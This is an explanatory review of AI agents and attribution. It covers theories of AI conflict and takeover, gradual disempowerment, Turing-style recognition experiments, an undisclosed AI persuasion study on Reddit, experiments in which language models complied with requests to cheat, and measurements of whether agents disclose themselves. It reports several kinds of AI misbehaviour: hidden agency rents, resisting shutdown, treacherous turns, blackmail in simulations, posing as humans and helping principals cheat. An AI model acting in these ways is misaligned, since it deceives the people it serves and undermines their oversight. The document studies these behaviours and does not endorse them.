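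The evidence that trade keeps the peace comes from humans. Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings are about people, who could not copy themselves and whose identity was seldom in doubt, so they only modestly support a claim about AIs.

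### Fights between AIs

AIs might also fight one another. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why artificial general intelligences, systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, would ever accept an outcome when they would all prefer a different one. Clifton's explanations include Fearon's two, private information and the inability to commit, as well as miscoordination. For example, two AIs might each commit in advance to a minimum demand, then find that their demands are incompatible.

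Capable AIs would have some remedies that states lack. An AI could give a rival a copy of itself to inspect, or two AIs could build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives several reasons why they might fight anyway. In a race, an AI may not have time to design a more transparent successor. AIs may become able to do great damage before they learn to explain themselves to each other, and some may always be too complex to verify. Openness also doesn't prevent two AIs from committing to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done.

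Some AIs might not regard a fight as much of a loss. Clifton suggests that training could produce spite if it rewards agents for beating their opponents rather than for doing well in absolute terms. A spiteful agent would accept some damage to itself if that did more damage to a rival.

Inspecting a copy helps only if the copy has the same goals as the agent that will later act. If an AI showed its rival a peaceful copy but sent an agent with different goals to negotiate, the inspection would prove nothing about the negotiator. So even between very capable AIs, whether a promise of peace can be trusted depends partly on knowing which agent made it.

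### Harm without an opponent

Other accounts of large-scale harm don't involve an enemy. In *TASRA* (2023), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify the risks of AI by accountability, based on whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as a unified group, and whether they act deliberately. Their categories include harm by criminals and states that use AI as a weapon, by companies whose products have larger or worse effects than they expected, and by companies that know about the harm and don't care. The most relevant category here is diffusion of responsibility, where many people create and use a technology and nobody in particular is responsible for the result.

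In one of their stories, employers use a freely available program to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some turn to crime. In another, companies hand over more and more of their management to AI because automated firms grow faster than the rest. These firms trade mainly with one another and, without attacking anyone, gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

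Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a similar process across a whole society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. A government funded by income tax, for instance, needs its citizens to work. If AI does most of the work, the government has less reason to serve them. The changes also reinforce each other, as when companies that profit from automation use the money to lobby for laws that favour more of it. People could lose most of their influence, perhaps permanently, without any AI trying to take it.

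Better identification would not stop this loss of influence, which might happen even if every automated company displayed its owner's name. Hidden actors would make it worse, since citizens can't boycott or vote against a decision-maker they can't identify.

Arbel and colleagues, who want AI-run companies to hold property, consider the objection that this would speed up disempowerment. They reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments could tax these companies and distribute the money because humans would still have the vote. This is a good answer to the worry about inequality, but it is less convincing against Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that voting will still influence governments once they no longer depend on voters.

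Economists have a milder account of what happens when an agent and its principal want different things. The agent may keep an agency rent, which is the extra benefit it gets because its principal can't see or control everything it does. Suppose an agent could finish a job in two hours of computing time, but claims to need three and spends the extra hour on its own project. That hour is its rent, and the principal loses it but may still be better off than without the agent.

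Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this idea in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that the economic literature does little to settle it. Its models seldom include agents far more capable than their principals, and they usually assume that someone can enforce the contract. If nobody can, the agent's share has no obvious limit, and the mild account begins to resemble the conflict-based ones.

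Loyal agents can do harm too. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies several principals who each send an agent to deal with the others' agents. The principals' welfare depends on control (whether each agent does what its own principal wants) and cooperation (whether the agents work well together). Both depend on how closely the parties' preferences match and how capable the parties are.

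Suppose two neighbours each send an agent to book a plumber. One agent might ignore its owner's budget, which is a failure of control. The agents could also fail to cooperate, even if both follow their instructions perfectly. They might bid against each other for Saturday morning until the price doubles, although one neighbour would have been happy with Sunday. Making either agent more obedient would not fix this. The incompatible demands Clifton describes are a more dangerous version of the same failure.

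### Comparing the accounts

The table compares the two families of accounts. The entries are generalisations, and some of the works above fit them only loosely.

| | Harm through conflict | Harm without a fight |
|---|---|---|
| AI goals | Goals that clash with those of people or other AIs | Almost any goals, including loyal service |
| Who suffers | The losing side, and often the winner too | Often third parties or the general public |
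| When people notice | Usually by the time an attack begins | Perhaps years later, or never |
| Relevant evidence | AIs that resist shutdown, conceal their goals or gather resources | Decisions that no human reviews, harm that nobody answers for, declining human influence |
| Remedies | Trade, believable promises, better measurement of AI abilities, limits on sudden gains | Records, liability, better coordination, institutions that keep depending on people |

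Most harm from not knowing who acted does not come through conflict. It requires no hostile AI, it often falls on someone who never chose to deal with an AI, and it can go unnoticed. But an AI preparing for conflict would also have reason to conceal its actions or pass them off as ordinary mistakes. An intrusion is therefore weak evidence of either kind of harm until someone finds out who was behind it.

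The evidence for each family also has a typical weakness. Much of the evidence for conflict comes from artificial tests. Arbel and colleagues cite simulations in which leading AI models sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information, but researchers had designed them to put the models' goals in conflict. The simulations show what a model can do under pressure, but are much less informative about how often such pressure arises.

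Theories of unnoticed harm are hard to test, because a lack of reported cases proves little and almost any state of the world seems to fit them. Researchers can address this by choosing a measure in advance, such as the share of investigated incidents in which nobody could name the operator. If that share stayed low as agents became more common and more capable, the claim about hidden actors would be much weaker.

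### Bargains and penalties need a known party

The remedies for conflict also depend on knowing who is acting. Goldstein applies his model to almost any kind of AI side, whether a single system, a swarm of copies or a company of different AIs, arguing that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players. This seems reasonable for explaining why a war starts but is harder to accept for ending one, because a treaty with one copy of an AI does little if the other copies don't consider themselves bound by it.

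Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player and leave open how to tell them apart. They suggest that copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, would amount to a single decision-maker. That may be adequate for a model of war, but their remedy relies on many small contracts, each of which needs a particular party. If someone supplies computing time in return for a vaccine and receives nothing, they have to know which AI to sue.

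Penalties also depend on knowing who acted. A penalty deters an agent when the chance of attribution multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. Suppose an agent could gain 10 from a fraud and would face a penalty of 50. It has reason to hold back only if the chance that investigators trace the fraud to it is above 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. If the chance were 0.1, the penalty would have to be above 100. Heavier penalties can make up for poor tracing only to a point, since a court can't take more than the agent or its owner has.

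This calculation assumes that courts never punish the wrong party. A penalty deters an agent only to the extent that misbehaving raises its chance of being punished. If an agent that behaved well would still face a 0.15 chance of the same penalty, the chance for a guilty one would have to be above 0.35.

In both the story of the twins and the attack-or-ignore game, deterrence fails because punishment doesn't depend on behaviour. Betty is never punished, whatever she does, because Anna always gets the blame. In the game, everyone knows which AI to delete, but the AI expects deletion whatever it does. Deterrence therefore needs an agent that others can identify and that has something to lose by misbehaving. Arbel and colleagues intend their algorithmic corporation to meet both conditions.

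This is why Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can't deter agents it can't tell apart. They add that people who use or build agents may prefer a weak link between themselves and their agents, even if they intend no harm, because a clear link exposes them to lawsuits.

Uncertainty about who the agent is can also defeat technical measures. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this helps only if the agent is trying to protect its weights. If the goals belong to a single conversation or to a swarm of several models, preserving the weights may not change the agent's behaviour.

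Arbel and colleagues argue against punishing only the humans, using the example of a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. The company may be liable if it hired or supervised the employee carelessly, but a legal system that could punish only the company would lack its most direct way to influence the killer. The comparison is only partly persuasive, because Wal-Mart can't retrain its employees' values or read a log of everything they do, whereas a developer can do something like both with its agents. Penalties on developers may therefore prevent more harm than penalties on employers do, as long as someone can trace the act to the right developer.

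### A far stronger adversary

The conflict-based accounts suggest a serious objection to all this. If an AI could defeat humanity without suffering losses, identifying it would not help. Goldstein excludes such systems from his model and compares them to humans who step on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein accept that neither trade nor the losses from conflict would restrain an AI of unlimited power. An AI might also make what writers on AI safety call a treacherous turn, registering properly and paying its fines for years, then turning on people once it was strong enough.

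Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before these incentives disappeared. It would need to be confident of winning quickly and with few losses, before humans could destroy the resources it wanted. It would also need to have nothing to gain from human work. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI with valuable uses for its time might hire humans for the same reason, even if it did every job better than they could.

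They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because the lawyer doesn't have to keep the accountant alive. If AIs ran short of something that humans also need, such as energy, an AI might give up more by supporting people than it gained from their work.

On the treacherous turn, Arbel and colleagues argue that if AIs had a legal way to acquire resources, courts could see and seize those resources. Other AI-run companies that profited from trade would also have a reason to help stop an AI that rebelled. This would give some protection against a single AI that kept its wealth in the open, but much less against one that hid part of its wealth, or against several that expected to gain more by joining the rebellion.

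The objection shows that attribution fails as a defence in the extreme case, but it doesn't apply to ordinary cases. Salib and Goldstein class GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, as a low-power system because people could turn it off instantly. But someone has to know which system to turn off, and during the 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face did not know to ask OpenAI.

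## Experiments on recognising AI and on delegating to it

Someone who doesn't realise that an AI is involved has no reason to ask which AI it is or whom it works for. Researchers have tested how often people recognise an AI, mostly with versions of a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Fewer experiments have tested whether people behave worse when an AI acts for them.

### Text conversations

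In the three-party version of Turing's game, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners at the same time, one a person and the other a machine, and has to pick the person (PsyPost, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this version in 2025. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73 per cent of games when it was told to play a character, according to *Who are you?* (2026), a later paper on imitation games. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 failed the test without a character to play.

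The judges picked the machine as the human in 73 per cent of games. If they had seen no difference between their partners, they would have picked it about half the time, so they evidently saw a difference and misread it. A judge who always chose the partner that seemed less human would have been right in 73 per cent of games, but this strategy would have worked only until someone changed the model's instructions.

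Better models seem to be harder to recognise. *Identity from the Outside* also describes an earlier test in which judges rated one partner at a time. They took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for a person 22 per cent of the time, GPT-4 54 per cent and people 67 per cent. But ability alone was not enough for GPT-4.5 to pass as a person, because someone also had to want it to pass and tell it how.

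*Who are you?* describes a much larger game, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of games against bots. *Identity from the Outside* distinguishes passing as a human from passing as a particular human. A fraudster who wants an agent to imitate a victim's daughter needs it to pass as a particular human, which these short conversations between strangers don't test.

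Longer conversations might give judges a better chance. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) also expected a language model to struggle in Finnish, because models probably learn from much less Finnish text than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In May 2026 they had 36 people play a three-party game lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Each player questioned another player and ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers at once, and recorded which seemed human and why. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the same description of the game as the human players and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a character for it themselves.

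The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Over the 178 rounds, judges were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times. The extra time apparently didn't help them, and the model passed without a researcher scripting its part. With only 36 final verdicts, though, the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The game also hid some clues, because judges could not see which partner answered faster and the software prompted the model to write about as many words as the human had.

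The judges' reasons are more informative than the totals. Segersven and Henttonen scored each kind of reason from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for chance. Judges relied mainly on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, in 58 rounds, and these reasons scored −0.35. In one of these rounds, a judge cited a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna". Looking for a personal history, feelings or tastes scored 0.14. Probing for known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29, but over only 24 rounds, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

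People can do better than chance if they ask the right questions, but many rely on clues that no longer work. Specialists may have an advantage. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model knew the slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

In a group, people also have to work out whether an AI is present. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) placed AI agents in some group discussions and found that participants' beliefs about whether an AI had taken part did not closely match the facts. Some of these agents kept the conversation going by asking questions, and 68 per cent of their contributions contained questions.

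### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

A judge in Turing's game knows that one partner is a machine. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested people who had no such warning. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply they find convincing.

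*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes how the accounts worked. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. Some replies drew only on the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. A third set came from a model trained on replies that had won deltas.

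The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and the team analysed the 478 that were not later deleted. Replies based on personal details won a delta in 18 per cent of cases, replies based on the post alone in 17 per cent, and replies in the forum's own style in 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for ordinary human comments. The team assigned posts at random to the three kinds of AI reply, but human commenters chose where to comment, so the comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison among the three kinds. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments the accounts made, or about 8 per cent.

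According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, no user raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. This is striking because the accounts made strong personal claims. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. But the users' silence is weaker evidence that they failed to recognise the AI than a wrong answer would be, because the team didn't ask them what they thought and some may have kept their suspicions to themselves.

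404 Media also reports that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from others without telling the accounts' owner. Users couldn't become suspicious of posts they couldn't see, so the filters may partly explain why users didn't speak up. A spam filter can react to how an account behaves without establishing that an AI wrote its posts, and a ban doesn't reveal who runs the account. The 34 accounts appeared to be separate people but all had the same principal. Users found this out because the researchers told the forum's moderators afterwards.

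### Voice and video

Speech seems to give people more clues. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 people in conversation with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mixed these recordings, most 20 to 60 seconds long, with conversations between people, and collected 2,968 judgments from 397 listeners. The listeners mistook the systems for humans only 7 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system, and recognised human speakers 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. The systems generally made sense and remembered what the other speaker had told them, but their rhythm was too regular and they seldom hesitated.

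In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), by contrast, listeners who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance, often taking AI voices for human and human voices for AI. One possible reason is that a scam caller with a script needs only a convincing voice, whereas the systems in the other experiment also had to hold a conversation. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this when they gave speech synthesisers ready-made scripts. The resulting speech passed as human more often than most of the conversational systems did, though less often than actual people. A scripted fraud may therefore be harder to recognise than a capable voice assistant.

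Video currently seems to be the easiest medium in which to spot an AI. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people, without warning, on video calls with agents instructed to present themselves as human. Afterwards, 80.5 per cent said they had realised within ten seconds, and only 1 per cent said they never had. Participants mentioned unnatural movement, tone of voice and facial expressions. The agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to answer, compared with about a quarter of a second in face-to-face conversation between people.

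Participants may have overestimated how quickly they recognised the AI. Barrington and colleagues asked how long it had taken them to realise that they were talking to an AI, which told them that they had been. Developers are also likely to reduce the delays and improve the faces. Participants rated the conversation itself "very realistic" more often than any other feature, so an agent that only writes would lack the most obvious faults.

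Barrington and colleagues tested existing detection software on the same calls. The best text detector classified 90 per cent of the samples correctly for one supplier's agents but only 74 per cent for the other's. Two other text detectors did no better than chance, and the audio and video detectors performed poorly.

Familiarity with AI makes people somewhat better at recognising it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8 per cent of the time and those who knew it least 64.2 per cent. But recognition would be harder outside the laboratory if AIs were only a small minority of the strangers people met. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are AIs, and a reader spots 60 per cent of the AIs but also suspects 20 per cent of the humans. The reader would suspect 30 AIs and 190 humans, so about six in seven of those suspicions would be wrong, and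 a sensible reader might well stop making accusations.

### Recognising the principal

Participants in these experiments were not asked whom the AI was acting for. Researchers could test whether people can tell by having them bargain with a shopping agent that works for the buyer in half the cases and for a rival seller in the other half, then asking them whose agent it was. Recognising an AI would not help them answer, because they would be dealing with one every time.

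*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* examines a related problem, in which people know who the other party is but not whether that party let a language model decide. When people could delegate to the model secretly, they did so in 41 per cent of cases on average, and they expected others to do it too. Payoffs were about the same as when participants knew they were dealing with a human (0.71 against 0.69 on the experiment's index), so in this setting people were no worse off for not knowing whether a person or a model had made a decision. But everyone still knew that a person was responsible for the decision to delegate, which someone facing an unknown agent may not know.

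### Cheating through a machine

Uncertainty of this kind may also tempt principals to behave badly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested the related idea that people will cheat more if they can get a machine to do it without spelling out how. American participants watched ten rolls of a die on a computer screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

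In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. In the second, they let participants in the delegation conditions choose whether to use the program, and about half did. The table gives the share who were completely honest, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two studies.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest | First study | Second study |
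|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% | 90–98 | 93–99 |
| Rules | Stated what the program should report for each number on the die | About 75% | 67–81 | 67–84 |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from | About 50% | 43–60 | 37–58 |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19 | 10–25 |

To cheat with rules, a participant has to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, a participant can ask for more profit without telling the program to lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, since people prefer not to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. They had not expected honesty to fall so far with rules, where the cheating was still explicit. This suggests that delegating has some effect on honesty even when the principal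 can't be vague.

The 15 per cent figure needs some caution because the dial had seven settings and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest. Setting it at random would have produced 14 per cent honesty, which is almost what Köbis and colleagues found. They got similar results after relabelling the two ends to refer only to profit, so confusion about the words is an unlikely explanation, but some people may still avoid the ends of any scale. This objection applies less to the examples, where a random choice among three would have produced 33 per cent honesty and participants reached about 50 per cent. The difference between 95 and 50 per cent is therefore safer evidence than the difference between 95 and 15.

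The experiment also differs from situations where nobody can tell who acted. The rolls appeared on the researchers' own software, which recorded each instruction, so participants had no reason to think the machine hid their involvement. If they cheated more through it, they probably did so because they felt more distant from the lie, not because they thought they were less likely to be caught. Agency laundering goes further because it involves misleading others about who is responsible, and no one asked these participants to justify the result.

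### Who carries out a dishonest request

Köbis and colleagues then replaced the simple programs with language models and compared them with human agents. They asked 390 principals to write instructions in ordinary English for a person and for a chatbot. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn five cents for each roll they reported as the principal intended. The principals said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions. The researchers found no clear evidence that principals asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to.

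The agents' behaviour differed much more than the requests did. When principals wanted a 6 for every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of the requests and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. About half of the human agents refused, although refusing cost them money. The difference remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and machines those meant for people, so it did not come from the way principals addressed each kind of agent.

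The team repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. On average, principals intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and humans 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. When principals wanted to declare nothing, machines complied fully in 61 per cent of cases and humans in 26 per cent.

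In the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, humans and machines declared the full income in the tax task equally often, in 35 per cent of cases. Most of the remaining humans declared part of it, whereas the machines rarely did, so people did less damage than machines when they cheated.

Instructions against cheating helped, but their wording and position mattered. Köbis and colleagues tried a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that false reports were dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each one either in the hidden instructions that a developer writes or at the end of the principal's own message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations, but the three newer models mostly stopped only when the ban came at the end of the principal's message. A principal who wants to cheat is unlikely to add that ban.

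These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may respond differently. The findings are also limited by the low stakes, since even someone who cheated as much as possible in the die-roll task gained only 25 cents and faced no punishment. Köbis and colleagues point out that cheating in such tasks predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling. That supports the task as a measure of personal dishonesty, but it doesn't show that delegation would have as large an effect on someone considering a serious fraud. Larger gains might tempt more people to cheat, but the threat of prosecution might deter them.

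Delegating to machines can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a 2022 paper, reports this effect in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough to prevent it. The paper also cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber with human agents, in which principals tended to choose the agents who would give least to others. Köbis and colleagues found a similar pattern when principals could see how agents had reported past rolls. The principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A principal can therefore get a dishonest result by choosing a dishonest agent, without instructing it to be dishonest.

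### Blame for a vague instruction

In the Köbis experiments, the researchers asked principals about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern. They did not test how observers would divide blame between an AI agent and its principal. They cite older work on delegation between people, including Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the blame* (2012), but findings about human agents may not apply to software, which nobody can fine or shame.

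One part of the die-roll study bears on how others might judge a principal. Outside raters read the instructions without knowing whether each was for a person or a machine, and classified 40 per cent as requests for some cheating. The principals themselves reported wanting some cheating in 25 per cent of cases. The raters may have recognised intentions that some principals did not admit, or read too much into innocent wording.

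Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". A log would record that sentence and who wrote it, but would not show whether the participant had asked the machine to cheat.

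## Measurements and surveys of agents in use

Product documents, website traffic, one unusual social network and surveys of companies provide evidence on how often agents in ordinary use identify themselves and whether the companies that deal with them can recognize them. Laboratory experiments don't show either. Much of the evidence from ordinary use comes from firms that sell ways to detect or manage agents.

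### What developers document

The latest AI Agent Index covers 30 agents, which Staufer and colleagues chose from 95 candidates using information available at the end of 2025. Twelve are chat products, such as ChatGPT Agent. Five, such as Perplexity's Comet, mainly operate a browser or a computer, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The table gives the entries relevant to recognising an agent. One agent can appear in several rows.

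| What the public documents show | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No default practice of telling users or third parties that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| A stable label and a list of network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| A label like that of the Chrome browser, sent from a home or local address | 6 |
| A cryptographic signature on each request to a website | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Watermarks on the media it generates | 3 |
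| No clear statement of how it treats websites' access rules | 16 |

The label is the User-Agent string, the text a program sends to identify itself when it requests a web page. It is easy to fake, so a website needs a published address or a signature to check it against. A Chrome-like label may not be meant to deceive, since an agent that works inside its user's browser sends that browser's label unless the developer changes it. But Staufer and colleagues note that one developer, Browser Use, advertises browsing "like a human", and that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

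Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, and they distinguish "none found" from a confirmed absence, so some of the 21 agents may disclose that they are AI. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The entry also combines disclosure to users, who know that ChatGPT is an AI, with disclosure to the people it contacts, such as a dentist, who may not. Each product counts once, however many people use it, so the Index can't show what share of agents' actions are undisclosed.

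In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer claims that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and content scrapers apart. Traffic data might establish this, though documents can't.

### What websites can see

Arkose Labs sells software that detects bots and fraud. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that the company classed 77.4 per cent of AI agent sessions as legitimate in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 7.9 per cent of sessions by known bots. Of the legitimate agent sessions, 97.7 per cent carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose Labs says that fewer than 3 per cent carried a "verified signature", so an agent that only gave its name would presumably count as undisclosed.

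Arkose Labs uses published addresses and signed requests to recognise agents that disclose themselves, and sorts the rest by their behaviour. Nearly every session in the count fell into the second group, so the software had to infer both that the visitor was an agent and that it was not malicious.

The first inference would have to be wrong very often to change the result much. Suppose Arkose recorded 1,000 legitimate agent sessions, 23 of them with verified disclosure. If half of the other 977 were people whom the software mistook for agents, the undisclosed share would still be about 95.5 per cent. If the software mistook some agents for people, the true share would be higher than the reported one, because the agents it missed would be undisclosed.

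Judgments about whether a session is legitimate are less reliable. Arkose Labs reports that nearly 97 per cent of what it calls "Instinct" sessions looked adversarial, though it linked none of them to an attack. Unless some attacks went unnoticed, the appearance of these sessions was evidently a poor guide to their legitimacy.

The signature on a request from ChatGPT Agent confirms that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but does not identify the customer who sent it. Websites could therefore probably verify the principal in fewer than 2.3 per cent of sessions.

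Arkose's customers are not a random sample of websites, and the company has a commercial interest in the result because its product is marketed as sorting harmless but unidentified visitors. But the low rate of signing is consistent with the Index, in which only one of 30 agents signs its requests.

Academic researchers have instead concentrated on whether an agent's behaviour can identify it. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) describes software that tells browser agents apart by what they do on a page. Timing helped most, especially how long an agent waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. Random delays made the software less accurate until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Claude sent requests quickly and steadily, Gemini slowly but evenly, and ChatGPT at the most variable intervals, though these patterns may change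 with the task or the website.

Akamai, a company that carries traffic for many websites, has tried to separate agents from people. It reports that agents often leave gaps of two to three seconds between mouse movements and go straight to their target. Neither pattern identifies the principal, and Akamai's model also misclassified some humans as agents, typically people who opened a page, clicked one link and left.

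Other counts measure the volume of traffic. *2025 Year In Review*, by Known Agents, a company that helps websites track bots, reports that bots made up about 40 per cent of website traffic in 2025 and that AI-related bots made up 29 per cent of bot traffic, which is about 12 per cent of all traffic. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that AI-driven traffic tripled in a year on the platform of HUMAN Security, another detection firm. These totals also include bots that do not work for a particular person, and they may leave out agents that pass for ordinary browsers.

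An agent that identifies itself may still go where a website asks it not to. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of identified AI fetchers on European sites with a robots.txt file reached a page that the file asked bots to avoid. PPC Land explains that companies disagree about whether the file applies. Anthropic says that all its bots respect it. Google says in its documentation that fetchers acting on a user's request generally ignore it because a person asked for the page, which in effect treats the agent's visit as the user's own.

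### Humans behind the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. The difficulty there was to tell when a human was behind a post, the reverse of the usual problem. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, discussed their own consciousness and issued manifestos against humanity.

The site's own records did little to show who was behind each agent. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that a human verified each new agent by email and a post on the social network X. But *MoltGraph* (2026) found one X account linked to 2,328 agents, when the next largest had four. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Wiz also found that the database was open to anyone, so outsiders could post as any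 agent. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that outsiders could not see the instructions that configured each agent.

Li therefore looked at timing. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at set intervals to check the site. Li assumed that an agent left to itself would post at regular intervals and that a person prompting it would make the intervals less regular. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.2.

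Li collected 226,938 posts over two weeks and could classify the 9,838 authors with at least five posts. Of these, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. The other 29.9 per cent were unclear. A further 46,094 authors had posted too seldom to classify. Li therefore labelled about 10 per cent of everyone who posted or commented as human-influenced and under 3 per cent as autonomous.

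The method's error rate is unknown because Li had no posts of known origin to test it on. It could fail to recognize an autonomous agent that wakes every four hours but doesn't always post. If the agent posts with probability *p* at each waking, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three-quarters of the time. An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and falls in the unclear group, even though no human has intervened.

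*Autoreflection* (2026) lists other innocent causes of irregular timing, including replies to mentions, limits on how often an agent may post, and a laptop that its owner has shut down. An agent that posts every half-hour for eight hours a day and is silent for the other sixteen because the laptop is off would score about 2.6, well inside Li's most irregular category. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes running its own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes and restarting some sessions by hand, but only to get the program running again after technical failures.

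Regular timing is better evidence of automation, but it doesn't show that the ideas were the agent's own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files where owners specify their agents' beliefs, personality and topics. An owner could put a manifesto in such a file and have the agent promote it on schedule.

Li's main check is a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which every agent needed new login details. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, which Li attributes to people returning before the scheduled agents. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent around the time of the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after it, and attributes this to scheduled agents returning before the people. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. If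 a person had to log every agent back in, an early return mostly shows that the owner was paying attention.

Li's most noticed claim was that none of six widely reported themes, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li could classify only four of the six themes' first authors by timing, three as irregular and one as mixed. Since 15.3 per cent of classifiable authors counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous author about half the time. The timing data therefore adds little support for the claim, though Li has other evidence, such as a fall in anti-human posts from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent after the shutdown.

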